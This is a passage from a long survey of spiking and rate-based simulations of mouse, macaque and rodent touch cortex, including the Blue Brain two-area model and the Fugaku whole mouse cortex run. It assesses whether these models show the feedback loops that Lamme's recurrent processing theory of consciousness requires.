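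Javadzadeh and Hofer's figures would make good targets for such a test. Silencing the simulated V1 should lower LM's firing by about a third. Silencing the simulated LM should leave V1's average firing roughly unchanged, change the firing of about half of V1's neurons, and make it harder to tell from V1's activity which of the two gratings was shown.

An older and simpler network joins V1 to the anterolateral area (AL), another of the small visual areas around it. Meijer and colleagues built it to go with an experiment. *Neural Correlates of Multisensory Detection Behavior* (2020) describes how they imaged neurons in both areas while mice detected images, sounds, or both. Neurons in AL were more sensitive to weak stimuli than those in V1. On audiovisual trials, activity in AL also differed more between stimuli the mice reported and those they did not.

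*V1 and AL spiking neural network for visual contrast response in mouse* (Mejias, 2020) provides the code for a model that reproduces AL's stronger response to images of moderate contrast. The model uses leaky integrate-and-fire neurons and synapses with short-term plasticity, meaning that their strength changes briefly with use. Synapses that weaken with use could produce this kind of effect. For example, V1 might fire 10 times a second at moderate contrast, with each spike delivering 0.8 units of input to AL, for a total of 8. At high contrast V1 might fire 50 times a second, but its weakened synapses would deliver only 0.3 units per spike, for a total of 15. V1's firing would increase fivefold while AL's input less than doubled, so at moderate contrast AL would be closer to its full response than V1 is.

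This result concerns how strongly each area responds and gives no evidence about what AL's feedback does to V1. For recurrent processing theory, the network is mainly useful as an easy starting point for a removal test.

In *Capturing behavioral and neural variability in multi-area spiking neuronal network models*, Sourmpis (2025) builds multi-area spiking models from recordings, then switches off part of a model and checks whether its behaviour changes as the animals' did when experimenters silenced the same part with light. Models that included more of the known biology did better on this test. It is a harder test than matching undisturbed activity because quite different circuits can produce the same firing, as Ito and colleagues' ten differently wired networks showed, and may only behave differently when part of the circuit is switched off.

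### Two touch areas from the Blue Brain Project

The Blue Brain Project, based at the Swiss university EPFL, built a large and very detailed model of rodent sensory cortex. In a 2024 preprint, *A biophysically-detailed model of inter-areal interactions in cortical sensory processing*, Bolaños-Puchet and Reimann took two blocks from this model that are connected in both directions. The data come from the primary somatosensory cortex, which handles touch. One block, area X, represents a primary sensory area, and the other, area Y, represents the next area up. Lamme's theory is mainly about vision, but its distinction between a feedforward sweep and returning signals applies just as well here.

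Each area has more than 200,000 biophysically detailed neurons in six layers. *A biophysical model of two interacting cortical areas*, the public release of the model, lists 60 types of neuron by shape, or 212 by shape and electrical behaviour. Within an area, the modellers placed synapses where the branches of two simulated neurons touch. The connections between areas end in the layers where anatomists find feedforward and feedback fibres. They are also mapped so that each part of X connects with a corresponding part of Y.

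Only X receives input from the thalamus. Both areas get random background noise, but Y's only other input comes from X, as Bolaños Puchet (2025) explains in *Principles of inter-areal interactions in cortical sensory processing*, a doctoral thesis on the model. So if Y responds to a stimulus, the signal must have come up from X, and if Y's response then alters X, the loop is complete.

The stimulus is a burst of activity in some of the thalamic fibres that lead to X. According to *Impact of inter-areal connectivity on sensory processing in a biophysically-detailed model* (2024), a conference presentation, the modellers adjusted the background noise and the number of active fibres until the responses peaked at about the times reported in the literature. The timing of these peaks is therefore not evidence for the model.

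X responded twice, first to the stimulus and then to feedback from Y. Of the models covered so far, this is the clearest case of a late response caused by a signal travelling up to a higher area and back. Pronold and colleagues did not isolate such a response in the clustered macaque model.

Bolaños-Puchet and Reimann traced the second response by manipulating the connections. The public release includes ready-made settings for blocking the pathways between the areas one layer at a time, and for simulating tetrodotoxin, a poison that stops neurons from spiking. Blocking one layer's pathway refines the removal test by showing whether the second response depends on that pathway or can arise through the others. The model predicts that pathways starting in layer 5 matter most on the way up and pathways starting in layer 4 on the way down.

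In the Jülich model, by contrast, feedback acted mostly through layer 5. Both results may be right, because the models differ in species, in the sense they represent, and in whether they had a stimulus. But the Jülich result was already in doubt, and the layer 4 result is a prediction that still needs testing in an animal, so it is too early to say which layers a loop of this kind runs through.

This detail makes the model slow to simulate. Five seconds of activity take 7 hours and 16 minutes on 1,000 processor cores, or nearly an hour and a half per simulated second. The clustered macaque model takes about four minutes per simulated second, even though it has about ten times as many neurons.

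### A second response that does not depend on the stimulus

Bolaños-Puchet and Reimann also tested whether the second response carries any information about which stimulus caused it. They gave X four stimuli, each activating fibres that end in a different place, and repeated them many times. They looked for cell assemblies, groups of neurons that tend to fire together. The assemblies active early in X's response were specific to particular stimuli, but those active late, during the part driven by feedback, were not.

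Information about the stimulus seems to decrease as activity goes around the loop. The earliest assembly in Y was specific to pairs of stimuli, which fits the map between the areas, since neighbouring parts of X can send signals to overlapping parts of Y. If the four stimuli are equally common, an assembly that identifies the exact stimulus provides 2 bits of information ($\log_2 4$), one that identifies only the pair provides 1 bit, and one that fires equally for all four provides none. Real assemblies are noisier than this, but the information falls roughly from 2 bits in X to 1 in Y and 0 on the return to X.

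This result suggests that the model would fail the fourth test, which requires a late response that distinguishes two scenes with the same local input. The late assemblies could not distinguish even four stimuli with different inputs. Those stimuli were not figures on backgrounds, so nobody has run the test itself. The model would need to change a good deal before a figure-ground display was worth trying.

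This conclusion is somewhat uncertain because an analysis of assemblies can miss information spread thinly over many neurons. Applying a decoder like Javadzadeh and Hofer's to the second response alone would be a more sensitive check. Silencing LM in their mice made the gratings harder to decode from V1, so real feedback evidently helps V1 represent the stimulus.

In a further simulation, a new stimulus reached X just as the feedback from the previous one was arriving. The two responses roughly added up:

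$$R(\text{stimulus and feedback}) \approx R(\text{stimulus}) + R(\text{feedback})$$

The effects of the stimulus and the feedback roughly add. If the stimulus alone produced 5 extra spikes in a group of neurons and the feedback alone produced 3, the two together would produce about 8. If the feedback had amplified the response to the stimulus, the total might have been 12, and if it had suppressed the response, perhaps 6. Bolaños Puchet takes this to mean that the neurons receiving sensory input and the neurons receiving feedback hardly interact.

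This matters as much for Lamme's theory as the missing information does, because the theory requires returning signals to *interact* with the early area's activity. In this model, the early area responds to the returning signals, but its response to a new stimulus is much the same as it would have been without them. A model can therefore have a closed loop and a late response that depends on feedback, and still lack the interaction the theory requires.

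Both shortcomings probably arise because the modellers drew the connections at random within anatomical rules. They call the resulting wiring "naive" because no experience has shaped it. In the mouse, by contrast, connections between areas preferentially link neurons that drive each other. Bolaños-Puchet and Reimann suggest adding plasticity so that the model could learn which feedback belongs with which input. Plasticity would also supply the link between recurrence and learning that Lamme relies on.

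### Six populations and a late wave in V1

A model of V1, the posterior parietal cortex (PPC) and the prefrontal cortex (PFC) has more areas but far fewer parts. Ciceri, Oude Lohuis and colleagues (*The Neural and Computational Architecture of Feedback Dynamics in Mouse Cortex*, 2024) built it to explain recordings from mice that had to lick when the stripes on a screen changed orientation. V1 responded in two waves. The early wave, which lasted until about 200 milliseconds after the change, was stronger for larger changes but did not depend on whether the mouse responded. The later wave was stronger when the mouse responded. Ciceri and colleagues found two similar waves in another laboratory's recordings, from mice that turned a wheel to choose the higher-contrast of two patterns.

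The model is rate-based, not spiking. Each area has one excitatory and one inhibitory population, and a single number gives each population's average firing rate. For the excitatory population of area $i$, with rate $u_i$,

$$\tau_i \frac{du_i}{dt} = -b_i u_i + F_i\Big(\text{local input} + \sum_{j \neq i} W_{ij} u_j + I_i(t)\Big)$$

where $\tau_i$ sets how quickly the rate changes, $b_i$ how strongly it decays, and $F_i$ is an S-shaped curve that turns input into firing. $W_{ij}$ is the strength of the connection from area $j$ to area $i$, and $I_i(t)$ is the stimulus, which only V1 receives. The values of $W$ come from anatomical data. The connection from PPC to V1 has a strength of 11.22 and the one from PFC to V1 only 1.29, so PPC's is nearly nine times as strong. Ciceri and colleagues set the other parameters by hand until the excitatory populations behaved like the recorded areas.

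They gave V1 a constant input for 500 milliseconds. A weak input produced only the early wave. With a medium input (2 picoamperes, in the model's units), a late wave followed in 71 of 100 runs. It did not appear in 24, and V1's activity overshot in the other 5. The runs differed only in V1's firing rate at the start, which varied between 0 and 0.05 spikes per second. The network is therefore close to a threshold, and tiny differences determine whether the late wave appears.

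To find out which connections the late wave needs, Ciceri and colleagues weakened or removed them one at a time and then all together.

| Feedback changed | Effect on V1's late wave |
|---|---|
| PPC to V1 | Even slight weakening abolished it |
| PFC to PPC | It survived some weakening if the stimulus was stronger |
| PFC to V1 | It survived complete removal if the stimulus was stronger |
| All feedback | It never appeared without feedback |

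Isolating either PPC or PFC from the rest of the network also prevented a reliable late wave. Ciceri and colleagues conclude that PFC is needed to start the wave but acts on V1 mainly through PPC, which has the "final veto".

They also cut connections during a run. With an input of 1.8 picoamperes, removing the direct connection from PFC to V1 at any point between 50 and 450 milliseconds prevented or ended the late wave. Near a threshold, almost any loss of input can determine whether the wave continues, which would explain why this result seems to contradict the table. With 3 picoamperes, the wave survived if they cut this connection between 150 and 300 milliseconds, but cutting any other set of connections they tried stopped it, even in that window. The comparison at high input is more informative because it separates a connection that the wave needs from one that only helps V1 cross the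 threshold.

This removal test is thorough and would be very hard to carry out in an animal. Experimenters can silence a whole area with light, but methods for silencing a single connection are either only moderately effective or too slow, and silencing the neurons that form it also disturbs the area they belong to.

The anatomical explanation is less secure. Ciceri and colleagues describe PPC's role as a direct consequence of the measured connection strengths. But they also gave PPC a time constant of 200 milliseconds, compared with 38 for PFC and 30 for V1, and a firing threshold twice as high as in the other two. A slow area that is hard to activate will tend to determine when a late wave begins, whatever the anatomy. Rerunning the model with equal time constants and thresholds would show how much the connections alone explain.

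The model also can't be taken any further through the five tests, because its V1 has a single excitatory firing rate and so can't represent a figure and a background separately.

### Why report makes awkward evidence

Ciceri and colleagues treat the model's late wave as the detection of a stimulus and compare it with global neuronal workspace theory, the "ignition" theory that Joglekar and colleagues also had in mind. Lamme's theory separates experience from report, so a signal that comes and goes with report is hard to interpret under it.

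When a mouse fails to lick, it may have missed the change, or it may have seen the change and not responded. If the late wave reflects the decision to respond, we cannot tell from its absence on these trials whether the mouse saw the change. If the wave reflects seeing, it should appear on some trials without a response, as the late signal did in monkeys that had become cautious about reporting a figure. An average over all the misses cannot separate these possibilities.

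Ciceri and colleagues conclude that the late wave predicts the mouse's response and may also reflect reward, but is not purely motor. When mice responded although nothing had changed, V1 showed no clear late wave in either set of recordings, even though frontal and parietal areas became more active in one set.

In *Multisensory task demands temporally extend the causal requirement for visual cortex* (2022), several of the same researchers studied mice, some of which had learned to respond to touch as well as to images. When the mice trained in both senses correctly reported a touch, late activity appeared in V1 even though there was no visual stimulus. Silencing V1 did not stop them from detecting the touch. Silencing it from 240 milliseconds after an image appeared made faint images harder to detect, but only for these mice. The role of late activity therefore depends on what the animal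 has learned to do, which would be unexpected if the activity simply marked visual experience.

The late wave also comes later than the figure signal in monkeys. In mice it begins only after about 200 milliseconds, and in the model it comes at around 400. By then signals have had time to pass repeatedly between V1 and its neighbours, so the interaction Lamme describes could be over before the late wave starts.

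The loop between V1 and LM is a better place to look for recurrent processing without report. Javadzadeh and Hofer repeated their measurements in untrained mice that only watched the gratings, and LM still influenced V1, much as it did in trained mice that saw the unrewarded grating. The untrained mice had no response to prepare and no reward to expect. A simulated V1 and LM could be tested under the same conditions without including the frontal areas that would reintroduce report.

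## The whole mouse cortex on the Fugaku supercomputer

In November 2025, Kuriyama, Akira and colleagues presented a simulation of the whole mouse cortex at SC25, a supercomputing conference in St. Louis. They ran it on Fugaku, one of the world's fastest supercomputers. The Allen Institute, which led the work with the University of Electro-Communications in Tokyo, says the model has almost ten million neurons, 26 billion synapses and 86 interconnected regions, though the paper's title gives 9 million neurons. All the neurons are biophysically detailed. The model covers both hemispheres, so there are presumably 43 regions on each side, including V1, LM and AL.

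The simulated cortex therefore probably has the wiring for most of the loops in the smaller mouse models. But the run the team released shows the cortex at rest, and they have not announced one with a visual stimulus.

### From two databases to a cortex

The University of Electro-Communications' *One of World's Most Detailed Virtual Brain Simulations* (2025) says the data came from two Allen Institute collections. The Cell Types Database holds recordings and reconstructed shapes of single neurons, and the Connectivity Atlas maps the projections between brain regions. The Allen Institute's modelling software turned the data into a network, and a new simulator called Neulite ran it.

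A leaky integrate-and-fire neuron has one voltage. Here each neuron is a tree of hundreds of small compartments, as Anton Arkhipov, who led the Allen Institute's side of the project, told GeekWire, and each compartment has a voltage of its own. In models of this kind, the voltage $V_k$ of compartment $k$ follows

$$C_k \frac{dV_k}{dt} = \sum_j g_{kj}\,(V_j - V_k) - I_k^{\text{channels}} - I_k^{\text{synapses}}$$

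where $C_k$ is the compartment's capacity to store charge, $g_{kj}$ is how easily current flows to it from a neighbouring compartment $j$, and the last two terms are the currents through its ion channels and synapses. With 300 compartments each, 9 million neurons would have 2.7 billion voltages to update at every time step. The University of Electro-Communications' Japanese release adds that the neurons have 15 types of ion channel and a changing level of calcium.

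According to the Neulite developers' summary of the paper, the run used what the Allen Institute calls perisomatic neurons. Neulite's public documentation, *Specifications and Limitations*, describes these as having their main ion channels around the cell body and a simplified artificial axon. Their dendrites have realistic shapes but mostly pass current along, so they largely lack the active responses that seem to help real neurons process feedback. The same is true of the neurons in the Allen Institute's V1 model.

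The wiring is harder to get right than the neurons. The atlas shows that one region sends twice as many fibres to a second region as to a third, but not which cells those fibres reach, so modellers have to choose the individual connections using rules and random selection. A network built from regional strengths alone would have loops between areas but not the direct loops between individual neurons that are disproportionately common in real mouse cortex. The Blue Brain Project's model of two touch areas had the same weakness.

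The public version of Neulite simplifies the synapses too, though the version that ran on Fugaku may have differed. It draws the exact position of each synapse at random from those the modeller's rules allow. Delays must be whole numbers, so a delay of 1.5 becomes 1 or 2. This hardly affects a long connection between regions but can change a short one by a third. There is only one type of synapse, whose conductance rises and then fades:

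$$g(t) = g_{\max}\, n \left(e^{-t/\tau_{2}} - e^{-t/\tau_{1}}\right)$$

Here $\tau_1$ sets the rise, $\tau_2$ sets the slower decay, and $n$ scales the peak to $g_{\max}$. If $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$ were 1 and 3 milliseconds, for example, the conductance would peak after 1.6 milliseconds and drop to 9% of its peak by 10 milliseconds. A modeller could choose a much longer decay to imitate NMDA receptors, but the formula would still omit their dependence on the receiving cell's voltage.

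### About 2,900 synapses per neuron

Dividing 26 billion synapses by 9 million neurons gives about 2,900 per neuron, or 2,600 if the true number of neurons is nearer 10 million. *Digital Twin Brain* (2023), in its survey of large simulations, describes an older mouse-scale model of the cortex that had 8 million neurons with 6,300 synapses each. The 6,300 was also a modelling choice, not a count from real tissue, so it doesn't show that 2,900 is too low. The Jülich macaque model has about 5,800 per neuron, not counting the synapses that deliver its background input.

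A lower number would matter mainly because it makes each neuron's input fluctuate more. If two networks gave their neurons the same average input through independent spikes, one with 2,900 synapses per neuron and the other with 6,300, the fluctuations in the first would be larger by a factor of

$$\sqrt{\frac{6300}{2900}} \approx 1.5$$

In the Jülich model, fluctuations of this kind helped to decide whether the network stayed in its low state or ran away.

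### A cortex without a thalamus

Arkhipov told GeekWire that the model lacks plasticity and neuromodulators and does not represent sensory input in much detail. Neuromodulators are chemicals, such as acetylcholine, that change how large parts of the brain respond, for example between sleep and waking. Without them, it would be hard to tell whether the model's resting activity corresponds to that of an alert mouse or a drowsy one.

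The model also leaves out everything below the cortex. A mouse brain has about 70 million neurons, so roughly six in seven are missing. Without a thalamus, V1 has no source of visual signals, and the model lacks the indirect route between areas that Pronold and colleagues suspect their macaque model needed.

The Allen Institute's separate V1 model solved the first problem with simulated thalamic filters. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* singles out that model for its close use of data from the circuit it represents. Connecting the same filters to the whole cortex would need new code, because the public version of Neulite accepts only constant current as input, not spike trains.

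The institute's video of the run shows 1% of the neurons, coloured by area, each flashing when it fires. According to the caption, the cortex is in a resting state. The run therefore cannot pass even the first of the five tests, for the same reason that the original runs of the macaque model could not.

ScienceAlert's *Supercomputer creates one of the most realistic virtual brains ever seen* reports that the team has already made discoveries about how brain waves synchronise and how the two hemispheres interact. It gives no details, and neither institution's announcement mentions these discoveries. They would be discoveries about the model until someone found the same effects in mice.

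### Thirty-two seconds for one

The team's main achievement was speed. Each simulated second took no more than 32 seconds to run, whereas Arkhipov notes that much smaller models with this much detail often run thousands of times slower than real time. According to the Allen Institute's *Computational Modeling* page, the run used 145,728 of Fugaku's 158,976 nodes. Each node has about 48 processor cores and handled about 62 neurons, or slightly more than one neuron per core.

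Multiplying the number of cores by the running time shows where the speed came from.

| Model | Cores | Time per simulated second | Core-seconds per detailed neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allen Institute's V1 (2020) | 384 | 90 minutes | 40 |
| Blue Brain's two touch areas | 1,000 | 87 minutes | 13 |
| Whole mouse cortex | 7 million | 32 seconds | 25 |

The last column is only a rough guide, because the cores differ in speed and the models differ in detail. Still, it suggests that the work per neuron was fairly ordinary and that the hard part was getting seven million cores to work on one network at once.

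Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026) explain in *CerebroSim* that a supercomputer's network is most efficient with messages of several thousand bytes, but spikes produce huge numbers of tiny messages to scattered destinations. In their own simulation, the average message was 357 bytes. They cite an estimate of 7.31 quadrillion operations per second for the Fugaku run, less than 2% of the 442 quadrillion the full machine can perform.

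None of these figures depends on whether the model resembles a mouse. Doubling the strength of every inhibitory synapse would leave the computer with nearly the same work to do, but it might silence the simulated cortex. To validate a model, researchers have to compare its activity with recordings, as Rimehaug and colleagues did for V1. Preferably, these should include some recordings that were not used to tune the model. Neither institution's announcement nor the developers' summary of the paper reports any comparison between the whole-cortex run and a recording.

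The Allen Institute calls the simulation a "proof-of-concept". Arkhipov told GeekWire that getting a simulation to run does not make it accurate or complete, and that making it realistic would take much more experimental data and model building.

Other groups have focused more on validation. *Modeling and simulation of neocortical micro- and mesocircuitry* describes the Blue Brain Project's model of rat touch cortex, which has 4.2 million detailed neurons and 13.2 billion synapses. Its builders calibrated it to activity in living animals and then used it to recreate five laboratory experiments, but the journal's reviewers thought a much smaller part of the model would probably have given the same results.

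A simpler model can also answer some questions about the whole cortex. *Realistic coupling enables flexible macroscopic traveling waves in the mouse cortex* describes a spiking network of one hemisphere, built from Allen connectivity data and given random input to layer 4. The researchers used it to study how waves of activity travel across the cortex. Because the network ran on a desktop graphics processor, they could try a broad range of settings. Tuning usually takes many such runs, and few groups could get that much time on Fugaku.

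A removal test would need surprisingly little of it. A hundred one-second trials with feedback and a hundred without would take

$$200 \times 32 = 6{,}400 \text{ seconds}$$

or about an hour and three-quarters, not counting the time to set up the network. The missing pieces are a realistic way to present an image and some reason to trust the response.

### Seizures, Alzheimer's disease and consciousness

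The announcements propose using the model to study how seizures spread, how damage from Alzheimer's disease moves through neural networks, and how brain waves shape focus. They also express the hope that researchers will be able to test treatments on it and that it will help explain cognition and consciousness.

Studying seizures looks like the most realistic of these uses, because they spread within seconds along the kinds of connections the model contains. Where a seizure starts and whether it stops depend on the balance between excitation and inhibition, so the model's balance would first have to match that of a mouse. Simulating a seizure would also raise an ethical question if the model could have experiences. Alzheimer's disease would be harder to study because it develops over years. Researchers could delete some of the model's synapses and see how activity changes, but without plasticity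 the remaining synapses could not adjust to the loss as they might in an animal.

The announcements mention consciousness only vaguely. They name no theory, propose no experiment, and do not suggest that the simulated cortex might itself be conscious. A team using this model to study recurrent processing theory would first need to supply a stimulus, but it would then have an unusual advantage, since it could cut the feedback to V1 from one region at a time.

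The team wants to go beyond the mouse cortex. Arkhipov says the long-term goal is "to build whole-brain models, eventually even human models", a direction the Jülich group has also taken with its human cortex model. Tadashi Yamazaki, who led the Japanese side, has a project to scale up circuit models towards a "human digital brain", and the University of Electro-Communications lists it as running until March 2030. A 2025 notice from the Japanese brain research programme Brain/MINDS, *Microscopic-Level Mouse Whole Cortex Simulation Composed of 9 Million Biophysical Neurons*, already calls the present model a "digital mouse brain", although it covers only the cortex.

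Arkhipov also thinks a whole macaque brain, with 6 billion neurons, could fit on Fugaku. It would run much more slowly, however. Each node would handle about 600 times as many neurons as in the mouse run, so if run time grew in proportion, one simulated second would take around five and a half hours. A hundred half-second trials, enough for a basic figure-ground experiment, would then occupy the entire machine for about 11 days.

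### Larger runs in 2026

By December 2026 the team had apparently not announced a second whole-cortex run, with or without a stimulus. Its published follow-up, a poster at the computational neuroscience meeting CNS 2026 in July, describes a version of the Neulite simulator for graphics processors, which many newer supercomputers rely on. On a desktop computer, this version simulated a random network of 8,192 neurons 16 times faster than the ordinary one. The developers plan to try more realistic networks next, such as cortical columns.

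Other groups have simulated far more neurons. Fugaku's predecessor, the K computer, ran a network of 1.86 billion neurons, taking about 41 minutes to simulate each second, according to *Digital Twin Brain*. In September 2026, Feng and colleagues at Sun Yat-sen University reported a simulation with 86 billion neurons, as many as a human brain has, and 100 trillion synapses. They based it on brain scans and ran it on 11.2 million cores of LineShine, a supercomputer in Shenzhen.

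The main results are again about computing. Feng and colleagues report a weak-scaling efficiency of 91%, meaning that the run took only about 10% longer when they enlarged the model and the machine together. They say the system makes human-brain models practical for studying brain disorders and testing possible treatments.

The model has fewer than 1,200 synapses per neuron, well below the mouse model's 2,900. Storing even these would take an enormous amount of memory, so Feng and colleagues developed a method that regenerates synapses with a fixed procedure whenever the simulation needs them. This works well as long as the synapses never change. If they could learn, the computer would have to store each one's changes, which would eliminate much of the memory saving.

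## How the models compare on the five tests

Nobody has yet shown that a stimulus to V1 in a spiking model of visual cortex sets off activity that travels up to a simulated higher area and back. In the table, "not shown" means that someone ran a suitable simulation and the effect did not appear, "not tried" means that nobody has published such a simulation, and "impossible" means that the model as built lacks something necessary for the test.

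| Model | Stimulus reaches higher areas | Activity returns to early area | Late response shrinks without feedback | Late response reflects the scene | Late response weakens under masking or anaesthesia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Macaque model (2018) | Not shown: V2 did not respond | Not shown: no signal reached V2 | Not tried: areas replaced only at rest | Impossible: no map of the visual field | Not tried: no late response to mask |
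| Clustered macaque model | Shown: all connected areas responded | Not tried: return to V1 not measured | Not tried: feedback never cut | Impossible: no map of the visual field | Not tried: single pulses only |
| Joglekar and colleagues' spiking network | Shown: about 16 areas responded | Not tried: return to V1 not measured | Not tried: feedback cut, but only peak rates reported | Impossible: no map of the visual field | Not tried: single pulses only |
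| Allen Institute's V1 alone | Impossible: only one area | Impossible: only one area | Impossible: no feedback to cut | Not tried: no figures presented | Not tried: no masks presented |
| Allen V1 with recorded feedback | Impossible: LM not simulated | Impossible: feedback supplied | Shown for currents, not tried for firing | Not tried: full-screen flash only | Not tried: would need new LM recordings |
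| Allen V1 joined to LM | Shown: V1 drives LM | Not tried: no published run | Not tried: no published run | Not tried: no published run | Not tried: no published run |
| Blue Brain's two touch areas | Shown: second area responded | Shown: first area responded again | Shown: by blocking pathways | Not tried: but late activity was alike for four stimuli | Not tried: no run designed as masking |
| Ciceri and colleagues' three areas | Shown: parietal and frontal areas responded | Shown: late wave in V1 | Shown: no late wave without feedback | Impossible: one excitatory rate per area | Not tried: single inputs only |
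| Whole mouse cortex | Not tried: run at rest | Not tried: run at rest | Not tried: run at rest | Impossible: no visual input | Not tried: run at rest |

Only two of the 45 entries are negative results, both for the 2018 macaque model. Another 23 are for simulations that nobody has published. So there is little evidence either way about whether these models have the activity Lamme describes. The two models that pass the removal test outright fit the theory poorly in other ways, since one simulates touch and the other has no individual neurons.

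The last column is the most surprising, because simulating a mask only requires adding a second pulse to a run that already works. The closest thing to a masking test is the Blue Brain run in which a new stimulus arrived together with the feedback from the previous one. The two responses roughly added up, whereas an effective mask should have weakened the late response to the first stimulus. But the run was not designed as a masking experiment, and an earlier second stimulus might have interrupted the first signal on its way to higher areas.

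### Loops without images, images without loops

A model can take an image as input only if its neurons are assigned positions in the visual field. The Allen Institute's model of mouse V1 assigns these positions but includes no other area. The macaque models include 32 areas, but their neurons have no such positions. This difference was already clear in 2021, when *Building a model of the brain*, a survey of published networks, listed the macaque model as reproducing resting activity and the mouse V1 model as simulating experiments with arbitrary visual stimuli.

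This division arose partly from the available data. Tracing experiments show how strongly two areas connect but not which of their neurons connect, and the more detailed connection rules from single-cell experiments mostly cover neurons that are close together.

Size is a further obstacle in the macaque. If information about a figure has to cross 20 millimetres of cortex, the simulated V1 should be at least that wide. A disc 20 millimetres across covers 314 square millimetres. At the model's density of 197,936 neurons per square millimetre, it would contain about 62 million neurons, 15 times as many as all 32 areas of the present model. Combining a loop with images is easier in the mouse, because its V1 is less than 2 millimetres across and the Allen Institute has already simulated roughly all of it.

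One might hope to turn the clusters of the macaque model into a rough map, with each cluster standing for one place and one orientation. The way the software builds the network makes this impractical. Pronold and colleagues report that the original model needed 9,116 separate connection commands. Dividing each population into 50 clusters multiplied this by $50^2$, to 22.79 million, which is why building the network takes seven hours instead of one minute. A coarse map of 20 by 20 places with four orientations each would need 1,600 clusters, and so

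$$\left(\frac{1600}{50}\right)^2 = 1024$$

times as many commands. At the same speed, construction would take about 300 days. The group suggests writing a special routine for clustered connections, which could reduce the number of commands.

The largest models are the hardest to validate. The model of the whole mouse cortex has about 39 times as many neurons as the Allen Institute's V1 model, but its builders have published no comparison with recordings. The V1 model has been compared with recordings and corrected several times, and its 2026 successor is fast enough to retrain overnight. Each added area brings more unknown synaptic strengths, and adding feedback usually means retuning what already worked.

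None of this prevents a removal test, which needs no new data and little computing time. Nobody has run one on the clustered macaque model, probably because its builders were studying resting activity and whether signals propagate at all. The Allen Institute's V1 model, joined to LM, comes closest to having everything needed. It has a closed loop and an input stage that accepts images, but nobody has published a measurement of what returns to V1, with the feedback intact or cut.

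A loop between two areas may still not be enough to produce the full figure-ground effect, at least in monkeys. *Proto-Object Based Saliency Model With Texture Detection Channel*, which reviews Lamme's lesion results, attributes the extra firing on a figure's surface to feedback from V3 or higher, and the extra firing at its border to V2 or to loops within V1. If that is right, a model with only V1 and V2 might show extra firing at the edges of a square but not in its interior.

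### Smaller models of context and rhythm

Much smaller models have reproduced some of the effects that the large ones lack. In *Contextual modulation emerges by integrating feedforward and feedback processing*, Di Santo, Dipoppa and colleagues (2025) model how stimuli outside a mouse V1 neuron's receptive field change its response. One effect they explain is the inverse response. When a drifting grating fills the screen except for a grey hole, neurons in layer 2/3 respond even if their receptive fields lie entirely inside the hole, but neurons in layer 4, which passes visual input to layer 2/3, do not respond.

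The model uses firing rates in place of spikes. Di Santo (2022), in *Unifying model of contextual modulation with feedback from higher visual areas*, describes it as a stabilised supralinear network. In networks of this kind, each unit's rate $r$ follows

$$\tau \frac{dr}{dt} = -r + k\,[I]_+^{\,n}$$

where $I$ is the unit's total input, $[I]_+$ equals $I$ when it is positive and zero otherwise, $k$ is a constant and $n$ is greater than 1. With $n = 2$, doubling the input quadruples the steady firing rate. The excitatory units would run away if inhibition did not grow along with them.

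In their preprint, Di Santo, Dipoppa and colleagues find that feedback drives the inverse response if it spreads widely enough. Suppose the hole in the grating is 20 degrees of the visual field across. Higher-area neurons that respond to the grating send spikes back to V1. If their influence extends 5 degrees into the hole, it reaches only the V1 neurons near the edge, but if it extends 15 degrees, it also reaches those at the centre. V1 neurons also fire more to a small grating when the surrounding grating is perpendicular to it. In the model, this happens because the same feedback adds to their ordinary response to the centre.

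The group first fitted a version with three classes of inhibitory neuron to ordinary stimuli, and the model then reproduced the responses to holes of different sizes without being fitted to them. An earlier abstract, *Unifying model for three forms of contextual modulation*, also predicts the effects of silencing the higher visual areas and reports that the model's predictions agree with the available experiments. This work comes close to what the figure-ground test requires, because the local input is the same grey with or without a surrounding grating. But the higher areas are inputs to the model, so V1 cannot change the feedback it receives. The main results also concern where neurons fire, not whether they fire late.

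Other effects of context need no feedback. *Stabilized Supralinear Network Model of Responses to Surround Stimuli* reproduces a range of them using only V1's local circuit, including in a spiking version. In *A comprehensive data-driven model of cat primary visual cortex*, which also models only one area, most excitatory neurons fire less when a grating extends beyond their receptive field.

One small model combines a loop, visual stimuli and a removal test. *Hierarchical recurrent temporal prediction* describes a network trained to predict visual input. Its builders showed each unit its preferred grating in windows of increasing size, then removed the feedback, and found that the suppression caused by large gratings depended on that feedback. The units are not spiking neurons, and because the measure was the average response, the result does not isolate a late phase. It still shows that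 the three can be combined when training, rather than anatomy, sets the connections.

Rhythms offer another way to detect feedback. *Large-scale laminar model of macaque cortex* (Mejias 2016) provides the code for a rate-based network, built from anatomical data, that reproduces oscillations seen in monkeys. Feedforward signals are associated with fast gamma rhythms of 30 to 70 hertz, and feedback with slower ones of 8 to 15 hertz. The model matched the recordings only when feedback ended mainly in the deep layers of the receiving area.

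This model has no spikes and cannot be shown a figure on a background. Rhythms are also a poor guide to a brief late response. One cycle at 10 hertz lasts 100 milliseconds, so a response between 100 and 200 milliseconds after the stimulus contains only one cycle, which is too few to measure a frequency reliably. Rhythms would be more useful with a stimulus that stays on for a second or more.

*Hierarchical Neural Circuit Theory of Normalization and Inter-areal Communication* models a smaller circuit of V1 and V2, with a separate parameter for the strength of feedback to V1. Lowering that parameter in steps could show whether a late response fades gradually or collapses at some point, which removing the feedback all at once cannot show. That would help with the question of a threshold, which Lamme leaves open.

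### Klatzmann's model and the workspace

*A dynamic bifurcation mechanism explains cortex-wide neural correlates of conscious access* (Klatzmann, Froudist-Walsh and colleagues, 2025) presents the most complete simulation of a response to a detected stimulus. Its model covers 40 macaque areas and was built from tracing data. Each area has two excitatory populations and one inhibitory one, all represented by firing rates. When V1 received a faint input for 50 milliseconds, its activity rose in proportion to the input and soon returned to baseline. On some trials, frontal and parietal areas then jumped to about 40 spikes per second at around 200 milliseconds and stayed there, and on others they fell back to 5 or less. For the same input, random noise alone determined which outcome occurred.

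A simplified version with a single area explains the jump. Like the Jülich network, it has two stable levels of activity, here near 0 and 0.5, and an unstable one between them, near 0.2. If activity is above 0.2 when the stimulus ends, it rises to 0.5. Otherwise it falls back to 0. A stronger stimulus makes activity more likely to pass 0.2 in time but doesn't change the level it then reaches.

In the full model, this behaviour depended on two types of receptor for the excitatory transmitter glutamate. Fast AMPA receptors carried the signal up the hierarchy, while slower NMDA receptors kept the higher areas active and contributed more to feedback. The model therefore predicted that NMDA receptors make up a larger share of the total in early areas than in higher ones. Klatzmann and colleagues tested this prediction against measurements from 109 regions of macaque cortex and found a strong correlation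 in the predicted direction ($r = -0.81$).

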